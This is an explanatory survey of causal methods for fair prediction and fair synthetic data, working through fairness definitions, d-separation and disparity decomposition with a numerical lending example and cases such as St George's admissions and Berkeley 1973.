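# Causal methods for fair prediction and fair synthetic data

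## Causal graphs, fairness definitions and synthetic data

Causal methods for fairness in machine learning start from a diagram of how a protected attribute, such as sex or race, affects an outcome, such as a loan decision. People decide which routes through the diagram are unfair, and the method tries to remove them. Some methods change the predictor, while others replace the data with an artificial table of invented people in which the unfair routes no longer operate. Anyone can then train a predictor on that table. *DECAF* (2021), by van Breugel, Kyono and colleagues, introduced a generator of the same name that produces such tables.

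### Why a model repeats past decisions

A predictor learns from records of earlier cases. If the recorded outcomes are decisions people made, the most accurate predictor is the one that best reproduces their decisions, including the effects of their prejudices.

St George's Hospital Medical School in London is an early case of a program reproducing human bias. A member of staff wrote the program to choose which applicants to interview, and modelled it on the admissions staff's existing choices. By 1979 its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings, and by 1982 it did all of the initial selection. The Commission for Racial Equality later found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a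 year may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The program had added no new bias to the panel's decisions. It did not need a column for race, which the application form lacked, because it used surname and place of birth.

In a recent parallel from lending, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) alleged in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* that the lender Earnest had trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary human decisions. The office also alleged that one input, the average default rate at the applicant's college, made the models more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones. Earnest admitted none of this in its agreement with the office.

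The outcome column can be biased even when it doesn't record a decision about the applicant. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) describe a city that predicts crime from arrest records. Neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, so a zero in the arrest column means only that the person was not caught. Collecting more of the same data would not fix this. In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2022) observe that models trained on data from a biased reality replicate its patterns, and that the dataset does not contain the distribution one would want, which is free of past biases. Removing the bias therefore requires information from outside the data, which causal methods supply through a causal diagram.

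### Why an institution might publish synthetic data

Turner, Stoel and de Wolf (2026), in *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics*, define synthetic data as unit-level data (for example, one row per person) generated from a statistical model estimated on real unit-level records. The statistician Donald Rubin formalised the idea in 1993 as a way to protect privacy. Statistical offices and hospitals hold records that would be useful to outsiders but that they cannot simply release. Statistics Canada, in *Statistical Methodology Research and Development Program Achievements, 2024/2025*, gives the usual motive for synthetic data, which is to address confidentiality while keeping as much analytical value as possible. This matters most for partners who have no access to the real records.

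Synthetic data is not private by default. Turner and colleagues warn that some generators can reproduce a real dataset exactly. Institutions therefore increasingly use differential privacy, which guarantees a limit on how much any one person's record can affect the released data. The privacy budget, epsilon, sets this limit, and a smaller epsilon means stronger privacy and more noise. The 2020 US Census data and the birth records in *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births* (2024) were both released with differential privacy.

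Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, point out that synthetic data can replicate or even amplify the biases of its source. This is roughly what one should expect from a generator built to resemble that source. But Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families*, see an opportunity, because whoever generates the data chooses the generating process and can edit it. For example, a regulator could publish a synthetic loan table with no causal path from national origin to approval, even if the real records had one. Saying exactly what such an edit does requires a model of how each column gets its values.

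### Structural causal models and the lending example

A structural causal model is a model of that kind. It consists of a causal graph, which is a diagram without cycles where an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly causes the second, and of one equation per variable. In the notation of van Breugel and colleagues, the equation for variable Xᵢ is

Xᵢ = fᵢ(Pa(Xᵢ), Zᵢ)

where Pa(Xᵢ) stands for the parents of Xᵢ, the variables with an arrow into it, and Zᵢ is random noise. The noise terms are independent of one another. That is a substantial assumption, since it rules out a hidden common cause behind two columns.

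Consider a bank's file of past loan decisions, with four columns that each take the value 0 or 1. A is the protected attribute. R is the applicant's qualification, B is the postcode (1 for a favoured area), and Y is the loan officer's decision (1 for approval). The model is:

- A is 1 with probability 0.5.
- R is 1 with probability 0.6 if A = 1, and 0.4 if A = 0.
- B is 1 with probability 0.8 if A = 1, and 0.2 if A = 0.
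- Y is 1 with probability 0.1 + 0.4R + 0.2B + 0.2A.

Arrows run from A to the other three columns, and from R and B to Y. No arrow joins R and B, which are independent among people with the same A. The last line can be written as an equation with noise, where Z is uniform between 0 and 1 and the loan is approved if Z falls below the stated probability.

There are four kinds of applicant in each group:

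| R | B | Share of group A = 1 | Share of group A = 0 | Approval chance if A = 1 | Approval chance if A = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The approval rates follow from the averages of R and B in each group:

- A = 1: 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.70
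- A = 0: 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.30

The gap is 0.40. The approval chance is a plain sum, so the gap splits by route: 0.20 comes directly from A, 0.12 through postcode (0.2 × 0.6) and 0.08 through qualification (0.4 × 0.2).

People have to judge whether a route is unfair, because this can't be calculated from the numbers. If qualification (R) is a legitimate reason for a bank to treat people differently, it is an explanatory variable, meaning one whose influence on the outcome people accept. Postcode is not accepted in this way. Van Breugel and colleagues give redlining, the refusal of loans to people in certain areas, as an example of indirect discrimination, because race affects where people live, which affects whether they get the loan.

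An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Setting everyone's postcode to 1, written do(B = 1), differs from selecting the people who already have B = 1. In the bank's file, the approval rate is 0.684 for people with B = 1 and 0.316 for people with B = 0, a difference of 0.368. But most people with B = 1 also have A = 1, which helps them in other ways. The approval rate is 0.60 under do(B = 1) and 0.40 under do(B = 0), so postcode itself accounts for a difference of only 0.20.

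### Reading independence from the graph

The graph alone, without the numbers, shows which variables are independent of which. The rule for reading it is d-separation, which the chapter *Multivariate Causal Models* in Peters, Janzing and Schölkopf's textbook *Elements of Causal Inference* defines path by path. A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point. Whether a set S of variables blocks a path depends on the variables in the middle of it:

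- **Chain**, A → B → Y. Holding B fixed blocks the path: among people with the same postcode, A has no further influence on approval by way of postcode.
- **Fork**, R ← A → B. Holding A fixed blocks the path: qualification and postcode go together in the whole file only because both depend on A.
- **Collider**, R → Y ← B. The path is blocked to begin with, and holding Y fixed, or anything that Y causes, opens it.

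A set of variables S d-separates two other variables if it blocks every path between them, and those two variables are then independent given S.

Colliders are the awkward case because conditioning on one can make its independent causes dependent. In the group A = 0, 20% of applicants have the favoured postcode, whether qualified or not. Among those in this group who got a loan, the figure is 26% for qualified applicants and 43% for unqualified ones. An unqualified applicant who got a loan probably had another advantage, such as the postcode.

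The same effect explains which variables belong to the Markov boundary, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others useless for predicting a target. The boundary contains the target's parents, its children and its children's other parents. In the lending example Y has no children, so its boundary is A, R and B. If the file also had columns for loan size and for an interest rate that depended on approval and loan size, both would join the boundary of Y. Loan size would belong there even if it had no effect on approval, because the interest rate is a collider between approval and loan size. The best possible predictor of Y uses only the boundary, so whether that predictor is fair depends on these variables.

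Faithfulness is the assumption that the data contain no independence that the graph does not imply. It is the converse of the rule that d-separation in the graph guarantees independence in the data. Faithfulness fails when routes cancel exactly. If the approval chance becomes 0.3 + 0.4R + 0.2B − 0.2A, so that the loan officers favour the group A = 0 by 0.20, both groups have an approval rate of 0.50. A and Y are then independent, although three routes still connect them. Exact cancellation is a coincidence, and most work in this field assumes that it does not occur.

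### Four definitions of a fair prediction

Write Ŷ for the prediction, as distinct from the recorded outcome Y.

**Fairness through unawareness** means that the predictor does not use the protected attribute directly. In the lending example, Ŷ = f(R, B), which omits A. A model can still infer much of A from the other inputs, as happened with surnames at St George's. For example, a loan applicant with R = 1 and B = 1 has A = 1 with probability 0.48/0.56, or about 0.86.

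**Demographic parity** means that predictions are independent of the protected attribute:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

This is strict, as it forbids even a difference that comes entirely from qualifications.

**Conditional fairness** means that predictions are independent of the protected attribute among people with the same explanatory variables. For every value r,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, R = r) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, R = r)

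The standard illustration is graduate admission at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. About 44% of the men who applied were admitted, compared with about 35% of the women. But women had the higher admission rate in four of the six largest departments, and they had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Anyone who accepts choice of department as a legitimate explanation for the overall gap will see little bias by the admissions committees. That explanation is contestable because a department's reputation can keep women from applying. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, the US Supreme Court rejected a similar justification, ruling that a high-school diploma requirement with no business necessity discriminated by race.

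van Breugel and colleagues treat conditional fairness as the general case of the other two. Leave R empty, and there is nothing to hold fixed: the formula turns into demographic parity. Put every input except A into R, and the formula compares people who differ in A and in nothing else. A predictor that ignores A gives such people the same prediction, so it passes. A predictor that makes any use of A gives some such pair different predictions, so it fails. That is unawareness. (The argument needs both groups to contain every combination of the other inputs, as they do in the lending example. Where a combination occurs in one group only, there is no pair to compare.)

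If the loan officers' own approval probabilities are used as predictions, they fail all three tests. The groups' average probabilities differ by 0.40 overall, by 0.32 among people with the same qualification, and by 0.20 among people with the same qualification and postcode. Holding more variables fixed shrinks the difference in this example, but it can increase the difference if one of those variables is a collider.

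**Equalised odds** means that error rates are equal across groups, or that predictions are independent of the protected attribute given the true outcome. For y = 0 and for y = 1,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y)

Equalised odds treats the recorded outcome as the true one, and here that outcome is the bank's past decision. A model that reproduced all of the bank's past decisions would make no errors in either group, so it would satisfy equalised odds perfectly and keep the gap of 0.40. Kusner and colleagues make this objection to equality of opportunity, the y = 1 half of the definition. They argue that if people in the training data did not have equal opportunity to begin with, enforcing the criterion will not remedy that. Equalised odds is easier to justify where the outcome is something like repayment, which the bank records but does not decide.

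The four definitions do not depend on the direction of the arrows in the causal graph. Redrawing the lending graph so that B causes A, with probabilities chosen to match, leaves the data unchanged, so every predictor satisfies or fails the same ones of the four. Other definitions, such as counterfactual fairness, do depend on the arrows. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction would have been the same had their protected attribute been different.

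### Interventions, datasets and measures

Angelozzi and Arcolezi group the standard remedies by when they act. Pre-processing transforms the data before training, for instance by giving some records more weight. In-processing changes the training by constraining or penalizing unfairness. Post-processing adjusts the trained model's predictions without changing the model, for instance by using a separate cut-off for each group.

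Researchers tend to test all of these on the same few tabular datasets. Adult comes from the 1994 US Census Bureau database, according to *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?* (2025). The version used in *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) has 48,842 records, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS is named after a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica compiled the data on defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. It reported in 2016 that the tool was more likely to wrongly label Black defendants as high-risk than White defendants. The usual task, according to *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (2025), is to predict reoffending within two years.

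Neither Adult nor COMPAS comes with a list of explanatory variables, so each researcher has to choose them. In one set-up on Adult, Golob and colleagues protect sex, race and native country, and accept education, occupation, working hours and a few other columns as legitimate explanatory variables. In another, they accept only years of education and working hours. On COMPAS, they accept the degree of the charge in all three set-ups and the number of prior offences in two.

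The Adult and COMPAS datasets both have known faults. Critics of COMPAS point to measurement errors and to its distance from real outcomes in criminal justice. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) acknowledges the problems with both datasets but includes them as de facto benchmarks, and adds a newer census dataset that Ding and colleagues built to replace Adult. A good score on Adult or COMPAS is better evidence of how a method compares with others than of what would happen if a bank or court used it.

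Two measures recur in the experiments. The parity gap is the difference between two groups in the rate, or mean score, of favourable predictions:

gap = | P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) |

Golob and colleagues give a hypothetical example from the Adult dataset. A classifier trained on a synthetic table predicts a high income for 50% of the men and 17% of the women in a sample of real people not used in training, a gap of 0.33. Testing on real people matters because a generator could otherwise score well by producing data on a fairer population. The gap does not measure whether the predictions are correct.

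The gap in approval rates between two groups can differ a good deal from the gap in their mean scores. A model that estimated the bank's approval chances perfectly would have a gap of 0.40 in mean score. If the bank then approved everyone with a score above 0.5, it would approve 60% of the group A = 1 and 8% of the group A = 0. The gap in approval rates would be 0.52, wider than the gap in the loan officers' decisions.

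AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen person with a positive outcome a higher score than a randomly chosen person with a negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Accuracy is less informative when one outcome is much more common than the other. On Adult, a model that predicted a low income for everybody would be right about 76% of the time but have an AUC of 0.5. In the lending example, even the best possible model using A, R and B reaches an AUC of only about 0.83, because the decisions are partly random.

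## Causal definitions of a fair prediction

The definitions below require a causal graph, unlike demographic parity, conditional fairness and equalised odds, and some also require the structural equations. They can distinguish an effect of the protected attribute from an association with it, and can separate the effects that travel along different causal paths.

### Counterfactual fairness

The definition by Kusner and colleagues applies to one person at a time. Write X for the person's recorded characteristics other than A, and Ŷ(A←a) for the prediction when an intervention sets A to a. A predictor satisfies counterfactual fairness if, for every person with X = x and A = a, every prediction y and every other possible value a′,

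P(Ŷ(A←a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(A←a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

Both sides condition on the same facts about the same person. The left side is the prediction with A at its actual value, and the right side is the prediction if A had been a′. In that counterfactual, everything that A causes may change, but the person's background noise stays the same.

Computing the right side takes three steps: abduction, action and prediction. As an example, suppose a loan applicant has A = 0, R = 0 and B = 0, and the score is the officers' approval probability, 0.1 + 0.4R + 0.2B + 0.2A. The equations must also specify how noise enters R and B. Suppose each applicant has two independent random numbers, uniform between 0 and 1. R is 1 if the first number is below the probability of qualification in the applicant's group, and B is 1 if the second is below the group's probability of a favoured postcode.

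1. Abduction infers the noise from the facts. The applicant is unqualified in a group where the probability of qualification is 0.4, so the number for R lies somewhere between 0.4 and 1. The number for B lies between 0.2 and 1.
2. Action replaces the equation for A with A = 1. The probabilities become 0.6 for R and 0.8 for B.
3. Prediction runs the altered model with the inferred noise. R becomes 1 if its number lies between 0.4 and 0.6, which has probability 0.2/0.6, or one third. B becomes 1 with probability 0.6/0.8, or three quarters. The average score is 0.1 + 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 3/4 + 0.2, or about 0.58.

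The applicant's actual score is 0.10, so the officers' probabilities fail the definition badly. They still fail it if the term 0.2A is deleted, because the applicant's score remains 0.10 but would have been about 0.38 on average had A been 1.

Had our applicant's A been 1, at least one of R and B would have changed too, with probability 5/6. Real applicants with A = 1, R = 0 and B = 0 are therefore a poor substitute for the counterfactual. They are unqualified in a group where most people are qualified, and have the unfavoured postcode in a group where most people have the favoured one, so their noise is different from our applicant's. They score 0.30, and using them as the counterfactual would make the difference look much smaller.

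Kusner and colleagues prove that any function of variables that A does not affect in the graph, directly or indirectly, is counterfactually fair. At the bank, A affects every other column, so such a function can use only the noise, which a method has to infer.

Sometimes the definition even requires a predictor to use A. In another of their examples, people of one race are more likely to drive red cars, and so are aggressive drivers of any race. Aggressive drivers have more accidents, but race has no effect on accidents. An insurer that charges more for red cars therefore overcharges the first group, even if it never looks at race. In a linear version, let X = αA + βU be the preference for red cars, where U is aggressiveness, and let γU be the accident rate. A regression on both X and A gives the prediction

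(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

The term in A removes exactly the part of X that comes from race, so in this example the predictor that uses A is fair, while the one that satisfies fairness through unawareness is unfair.

A harder objection is that a counterfactually fair score may harm borrowers after the loan. Suppose the bank predicts repayment, and customers avoid businesses whose owners have A = 0. The score ignores this disadvantage, but the owner will still face it and may end up in debt. Silva (2024), who helped write the original definition, acknowledges the risk in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, and answers that public funds or tax incentives for banks could cover more of the cost when such a business fails. Without such a policy, the bank and the borrower bear the cost between them.

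### The Berkeley case and legitimate mediators

Counterfactual fairness treats the whole effect of A as unfair, including the part that runs through qualification. The Berkeley admissions case shows why many people find this too strict. In the usual graph, sex affects which department people apply to, department affects admission, and sex may also affect admission directly. Department is a mediator, a variable that carries part of an effect. Committees that never looked at sex would still violate counterfactual fairness, because a rejected woman might have applied to an easier department had she been a man. In an appendix, Kusner and colleagues judge the difference in rejection rates acceptable if the choice of department is under the applicant's control. They add a path-dependent version of their definition for such cases.

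If department is legitimate, the committees are fair as long as there is no direct arrow from sex to admission. In the original 1975 analysis, Peter Bickel and colleagues compared men and women within each department and found that, after adjusting for department, women had a slightly higher admission rate. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) sets out what this comparison assumes. Suppose nothing unrecorded affects both department and admission. One can then define the absence of direct discrimination by the graph, by interventions or by counterfactuals, and these definitions are not all equivalent. But with only the admissions records, they all lead to the same test of whether sex and admission are independent given department.

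The statistician William Kruskal objected to that assumption in an exchange with Bickel. Suppose stronger candidates tend to choose harder departments, but the data don't record candidates' strength. Department is then a collider between sex and strength, so comparing men and women within one department may mean comparing candidates of different strength.

Bhadane and colleagues allow for such hidden causes by borrowing a test from another problem. An instrumental variable is one that affects an outcome only through some treatment, and researchers use it when hidden causes affect both the treatment and the outcome. If sex has no direct effect on admission, then sex is an instrument, department is the treatment and admission is the outcome. The data must then obey inequalities that Judea Pearl published in 1995. For each department d, taking the larger of the values for men and women in each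 term,

max P(applies to d and is admitted | sex) + max P(applies to d and is rejected | sex) ≤ 1

A violation would be evidence of a direct effect. For example, if 80% of the men and 80% of the women applied to one department, which admitted all the men and none of the women, the sum would be 1.6, above the limit of 1. But a department can only violate the inequality if its share of the men and its share of the women add up to more than 1. Berkeley had 12,763 applicants spread over 101 departments, so the inequalities hold there almost regardless of what the committees did. Bhadane and colleagues also prove that the inequalities are sharp in this setting, meaning that any data that satisfy them fit some model without a direct effect. Once one allows for hidden causes, nobody can tell from the admissions table whether the committees discriminated.

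### Path-specific fairness

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination in general as an effect of the protected attribute along routes that people have judged impermissible. They cite a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central question is what the employer would have done had the employee been of a different race, sex or religion "and everything else had been the same". For a woman, this means changing the sex the employer perceives while keeping her qualifications the same. The outcome is then Y(a′, M(a)), where the protected attribute A is set to a′ on the direct route and the mediator M, here her qualifications, keeps the value it would have under a. Researchers approximate this by sending employers identical CVs under different names.

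Whether a route is unfair depends on the case. In Nabi and Shpitser's example, failing a physical fitness test may be a proper reason to reject an applicant for a construction job but not for an accounting job. Their definition limits the average effect along the unfair routes to a level the user sets.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, apply the idea to the individual. A decision is fair if it would have been the same in a world where the person's protected attribute had been different along the unfair routes only. For the applicant with A = R = B = 0, the counterfactual score depends on which routes count as unfair:

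| Routes judged unfair | Average score had A been 1 along those routes |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| Direct | 0.30 |
| Direct and postcode | 0.45 |
| Direct, postcode and qualification | 0.58 |

The last row is ordinary counterfactual fairness. *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) notes that, in general, the path-specific definition reduces to counterfactual fairness when every path counts as unfair.

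Looking at routes separately also exposes effects that offset each other. In an example from *Causal Fairness Analysis*, belonging to one sex lowers an employee's performance, which lowers pay by one unit, but it also raises pay directly by one unit. Pay then satisfies the equation for counterfactual fairness, even though the employer pays one sex more for the same work. Silva replies that the definition is meant for building new predictors, not for auditing existing salaries, and that its path-specific versions can handle such a case. The reply is fair, but in making it Silva concedes that the basic definition constrains only the total effect.

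### Unresolved and proxy discrimination

Judging every route separately is laborious in a large graph. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, label the variables instead. They call an explanatory variable a resolving variable. A prediction exhibits **unresolved discrimination** if a directed path, one that follows the arrows all the way, leads from A to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. If qualification is the only resolving variable at the bank, the officers' score has two such paths, the direct one and the one through postcode. A score that uses only R has no such path.

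This definition takes what Kilbertus and colleagues call the sceptic's viewpoint, in which every route from A is suspect until something justifies it. From the opposite, benevolent viewpoint, every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. A proxy is a variable, such as a name or a postcode, that depends on A and should not affect the decision. With postcode as the proxy, a predictor exhibits no **proxy discrimination** if

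P(Ŷ | do(B = 0)) = P(Ŷ | do(B = 1))

The officers' score fails because its average is 0.40 under do(B = 0) and 0.60 under do(B = 1). The score 0.2 + 0.4R + 0.2A passes, even though it uses the protected attribute directly. The benevolent viewpoint protects only against discrimination through the listed proxies. Its advantage is that the intervention makes practical sense, since a researcher can easily change the name on an application but cannot assign a race to an applicant at random.

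Labelling variables as resolving allows fewer distinctions than labelling paths as fair or unfair. Suppose that favoured postcodes have better schools, so that there is also a path from A through postcode and qualification to the decision. This path cannot count as unresolved discrimination, because qualification resolves it. Under the path-specific definition, one could still call the path unfair and correct for the part of a person's qualification that comes from the effect of A on postcode.

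Kilbertus and colleagues also prove that data alone cannot determine, in general, whether a predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination. They take two graphs that can produce the same distribution. The most accurate predictor is the same function of the data in both graphs, but it exhibits unresolved discrimination in only one. The proof needs a violation of faithfulness, but they argue that such violations arise naturally when people design predictors, because a designer may deliberately cancel one path against another.

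### Justifiable fairness

Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues (2019), in *Capuchin*, wanted a definition that involves no claims about what would have happened to a particular person. They use only interventions, and they call explanatory variables admissible. Let K be any set of variables other than A and the prediction. A predictor is K-fair if, for every value k and every prediction y,

P(Ŷ = y | do(A = 0), do(K = k)) = P(Ŷ = y | do(A = 1), do(K = k))

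A prediction is **justifiably fair** if it is K-fair for every set K that contains all the explanatory variables. Checking the larger sets matters because unfair effects can cancel on average. For example, applicants to a college might choose at random between two equally popular departments, one that admits only qualified men and one that admits only qualified women. Sex then has no effect on the overall admission rate, but it has a large effect once an intervention fixes the department.

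The graph gives a simpler criterion. The predictor is justifiably fair if every directed path from A to the prediction passes through an explanatory variable. Under faithfulness the converse also holds, so justifiable fairness is equivalent to the absence of unresolved discrimination. Salimi and colleagues also prove that the predictor is justifiably fair if the Markov boundary of the prediction contains only explanatory variables, which can be checked without a graph.

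Justifiable fairness resembles conditional fairness, but it fixes the explanatory variables by intervention, whereas conditional fairness selects people who already share them. At the bank this makes no difference. The officers' average scores differ by 0.32 between the groups at each level of R, whichever way one fixes R. It does make a difference at a second college in *Capuchin*, where both departments admit every qualified applicant and nobody else. Half of each sex is qualified, but men and women choose departments differently:

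| | Women admitted | Men admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 80% | 100% |
| Department B | 20% | 44% |
| Whole college | 50% | 50% |

The figures are consistent with half the women applying to each department and a tenth of the men, all of them qualified, applying to department A. Women have the lower admission rate in both departments, so the college fails conditional fairness with department as the explanatory variable, even though nobody's sex affected the decision. Department is a collider between sex and qualification, and looking only at the applicants to one department makes sex and qualification dependent. If an intervention sent everyone to department A, the department would admit half of each sex, so the college is justifiably fair.

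Definitions that avoid individual counterfactuals miss some unfairness. Suppose a college admits half its applicants only if they are men and the other half only if they are women, and an unrecorded factor determines which half an applicant is in. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that their definition would count this college as fair. Kusner and colleagues had objected to criteria based on average effects because half the population could suffer strong discrimination while the other half benefits from it.

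### Splitting a disparity into parts

A court or regulator may want to know whether an unfair route exists and how much of a gap each route explains. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2018) splits the difference between two groups into three parts. The direct part runs from A to the decision without passing through other variables, and the indirect part runs through mediators. The spurious part comes from common causes of A and the decision, so it is not an effect of A.

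Let W stand for the mediators, which are R and B at the bank. Write Y(1) for the decision had A been 1, and Y(1, W(0)) for the decision had A been 1 on the direct route only. With the signs arranged so that the parts add up, the split is

- direct: P(Y(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0) = 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20
- indirect: P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y(1, W(0)) = 1 | A = 0) = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20
- spurious: P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y(1) = 1 | A = 0) = 0.70 − 0.70 = 0

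All three lines start from the people in group A = 0. If the officers treated them as members of the other group but their qualifications and postcodes stayed the same, their approval rate would rise from 0.30 to 0.50. If their qualifications and postcodes changed as well, it would reach 0.70. This further increase of 0.20 is the indirect effect, with 0.12 due to postcode and 0.08 to qualification. There is no spurious effect because nothing in the model causes A.

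Adding the lines cancels the intermediate terms, so the three parts sum to the gap whatever the equations are. The size of each part can depend on the order in which one switches the routes. The order does not matter for the bank's score, which is a plain sum. If qualification counted for more when A = 1, however, some of the gap would belong jointly to the direct route and the qualification route, and the order would determine which of them it was counted under.

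Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate the spurious part with a company that hires only people with a high level of education. In their example, education also makes people less religious, and the gap in hiring rates between believers and non-believers is 1, the largest possible. The usual measures of causal effect are all zero because religion has no effect on hiring, either directly or through where people live, so the entire gap is spurious.

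Common causes can also hide discrimination. Nabi and Shpitser invent a dataset in which employers discriminate against applicants with a criminal conviction but still hire 6.0% of them, compared with 5.2% of applicants without one. The applicants with convictions have the higher rate because nearly all of them are men, whom these employers prefer. If convictions occurred at random, employers would hire 3.5% of people with one and 12.5% of people without.

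Researchers still use the three-way split. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) restates it for the effect of race on recidivism scores.

### Business necessity

US discrimination law has two main doctrines. The disparate treatment doctrine forbids using the protected attribute itself in a decision. The disparate impact doctrine concerns practices that look neutral but harm one group, though an employer can defend such a practice as a business necessity. *Causal Fairness Analysis* associates disparate treatment with the direct route. For disparate impact, the question is how much of the gap comes from routes that business necessity does not cover.

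The path-specific definitions require unfair routes to have no effect, but don't limit the effect of the others. Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, add the rule that along a route covered by business necessity, the protected attribute should have the same effect on the prediction as on the recorded outcome. If only qualification is a business necessity at the bank, the prediction should have a gap of 0.08. The score 0.3 + 0.4R has this gap, with averages of 0.54 and 0.46 in the two groups. The score 0.1 + 0.8R also relies on qualification alone, so it is justifiably fair, but its gap is 0.16. The rule excludes this score because it exaggerates the importance of qualification.

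This connects demographic parity and predictive parity, which usually conflict. If no route is a business necessity, the direct, indirect and spurious parts must all be zero, which gives demographic parity. If every route is a business necessity, the result is predictive parity, meaning that among people with the same score, the outcome is equally common in both groups. Except in degenerate cases, no predictor can satisfy both criteria unless the outcome is independent of A. Plečko and Bareinboim treat the two as ends of a range, and the choice of necessary routes determines where a predictor's requirement falls between them. In the lending example, the permitted gap is 0 with no necessary routes, 0.08 with qualification, 0.20 with qualification and postcode, and 0.40 with all three.

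The rule uses the recorded outcome to set how much a legitimate reason should count. This is reasonable if the outcome is repayment. But if the outcome is the officers' own decision, and the officers give too much weight to diplomas, predictions that follow the rule will repeat that mistake.

### Whether counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity

In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that counterfactual fairness, the most famous of these definitions, adds little to demographic parity, one of the simplest. They offer a theorem in each direction between the two definitions.

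The first is that a counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, assuming that the background variables are independent of A and that the predictor is computed from them. Averaging the equation that defines counterfactual fairness over everyone in a group then gives the same distribution of predictions for each group. At the bank, for example, a score computed from an applicant's two random numbers would have the same distribution in both groups, because the numbers do not depend on A.

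The second theorem starts with any predictor that satisfies demographic parity and uses its output as the background variable. A new predictor returns this variable. The variable is independent of A because the original predictor satisfies demographic parity. Changing A while holding the variable fixed leaves the new predictor's output unchanged, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair.

Silva rejects the second theorem, arguing that calling a number a background variable does not make it a cause of anything. His counterexample uses a characteristic X, such as a test score, that is normally distributed in each group. The predictor is (X − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of X in the person's own group, so it satisfies demographic parity. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on the correlation ρ between the scores the same person would have with A = 0 and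 with A = 1. Someone one standard deviation above their group's mean would, on average, be ρ standard deviations above the mean in the other group. The two predictions agree for everyone only if ρ = 1, and no experiment can measure ρ because nobody belongs to both groups.

A similar construction works for the bank's file. Suppose a predictor approves everyone who has their own group's more common postcode, which is B = 0 in group A = 0 and B = 1 in group A = 1. It approves 80% of each group, so it satisfies demographic parity. With the noise as above, an approved applicant from group A = 0 would have a three-quarters chance of having B = 1 if A had been 1. Otherwise they would have been refused the loan, so the predictor is not counterfactually fair. Now suppose one equation is changed so that, in group A = 1, B = 1 when the random number is above 0.2 rather than below 0.8. The probability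 is still 0.8, and the file looks exactly the same. But anyone who has the common postcode in one group would now have the common postcode in the other, so the predictor is counterfactually fair. In their proof, Rosenblatt and Witter in effect choose the second model because it makes the predictor counterfactually fair.

Silva accepts the first theorem only in a restricted setting. The theorem fails if the predictor uses a variable that comes before A and is associated with it. In the example of the company that hires on education, religion does not affect education, so the hiring rule is counterfactually fair, but the gap between believers and non-believers is 1. The theorem also fails if an unrecorded variable affects both A and the background variables, and it does not apply to path-specific versions, which deliberately allow some differences.

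An appendix to the original paper on counterfactual fairness already gave a condition for this direction. Kusner and colleagues require that A and X determine the exact values of the background variables the predictor uses, and that any recorded variables it uses are independent of A given those values. Their argument also relies on the background variables being independent of A. For example, if a test score equals αA plus noise, subtracting αA recovers the noise exactly, and a prediction based on the noise satisfies demographic parity.

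The bank cannot recover the random number behind R exactly from its columns of zeros and ones. Its best guess is the middle of the number's possible range. For qualified applicants that is 0.2 in group A = 0 and 0.3 in group A = 1, and for unqualified applicants it is 0.7 and 0.8. A bank that approved everyone with a best guess below 0.25 would approve 40% of group A = 0 and nobody in group A = 1. A predictor based on noise that is independent of A can therefore violate demographic parity, because it has to use an estimate of that noise.

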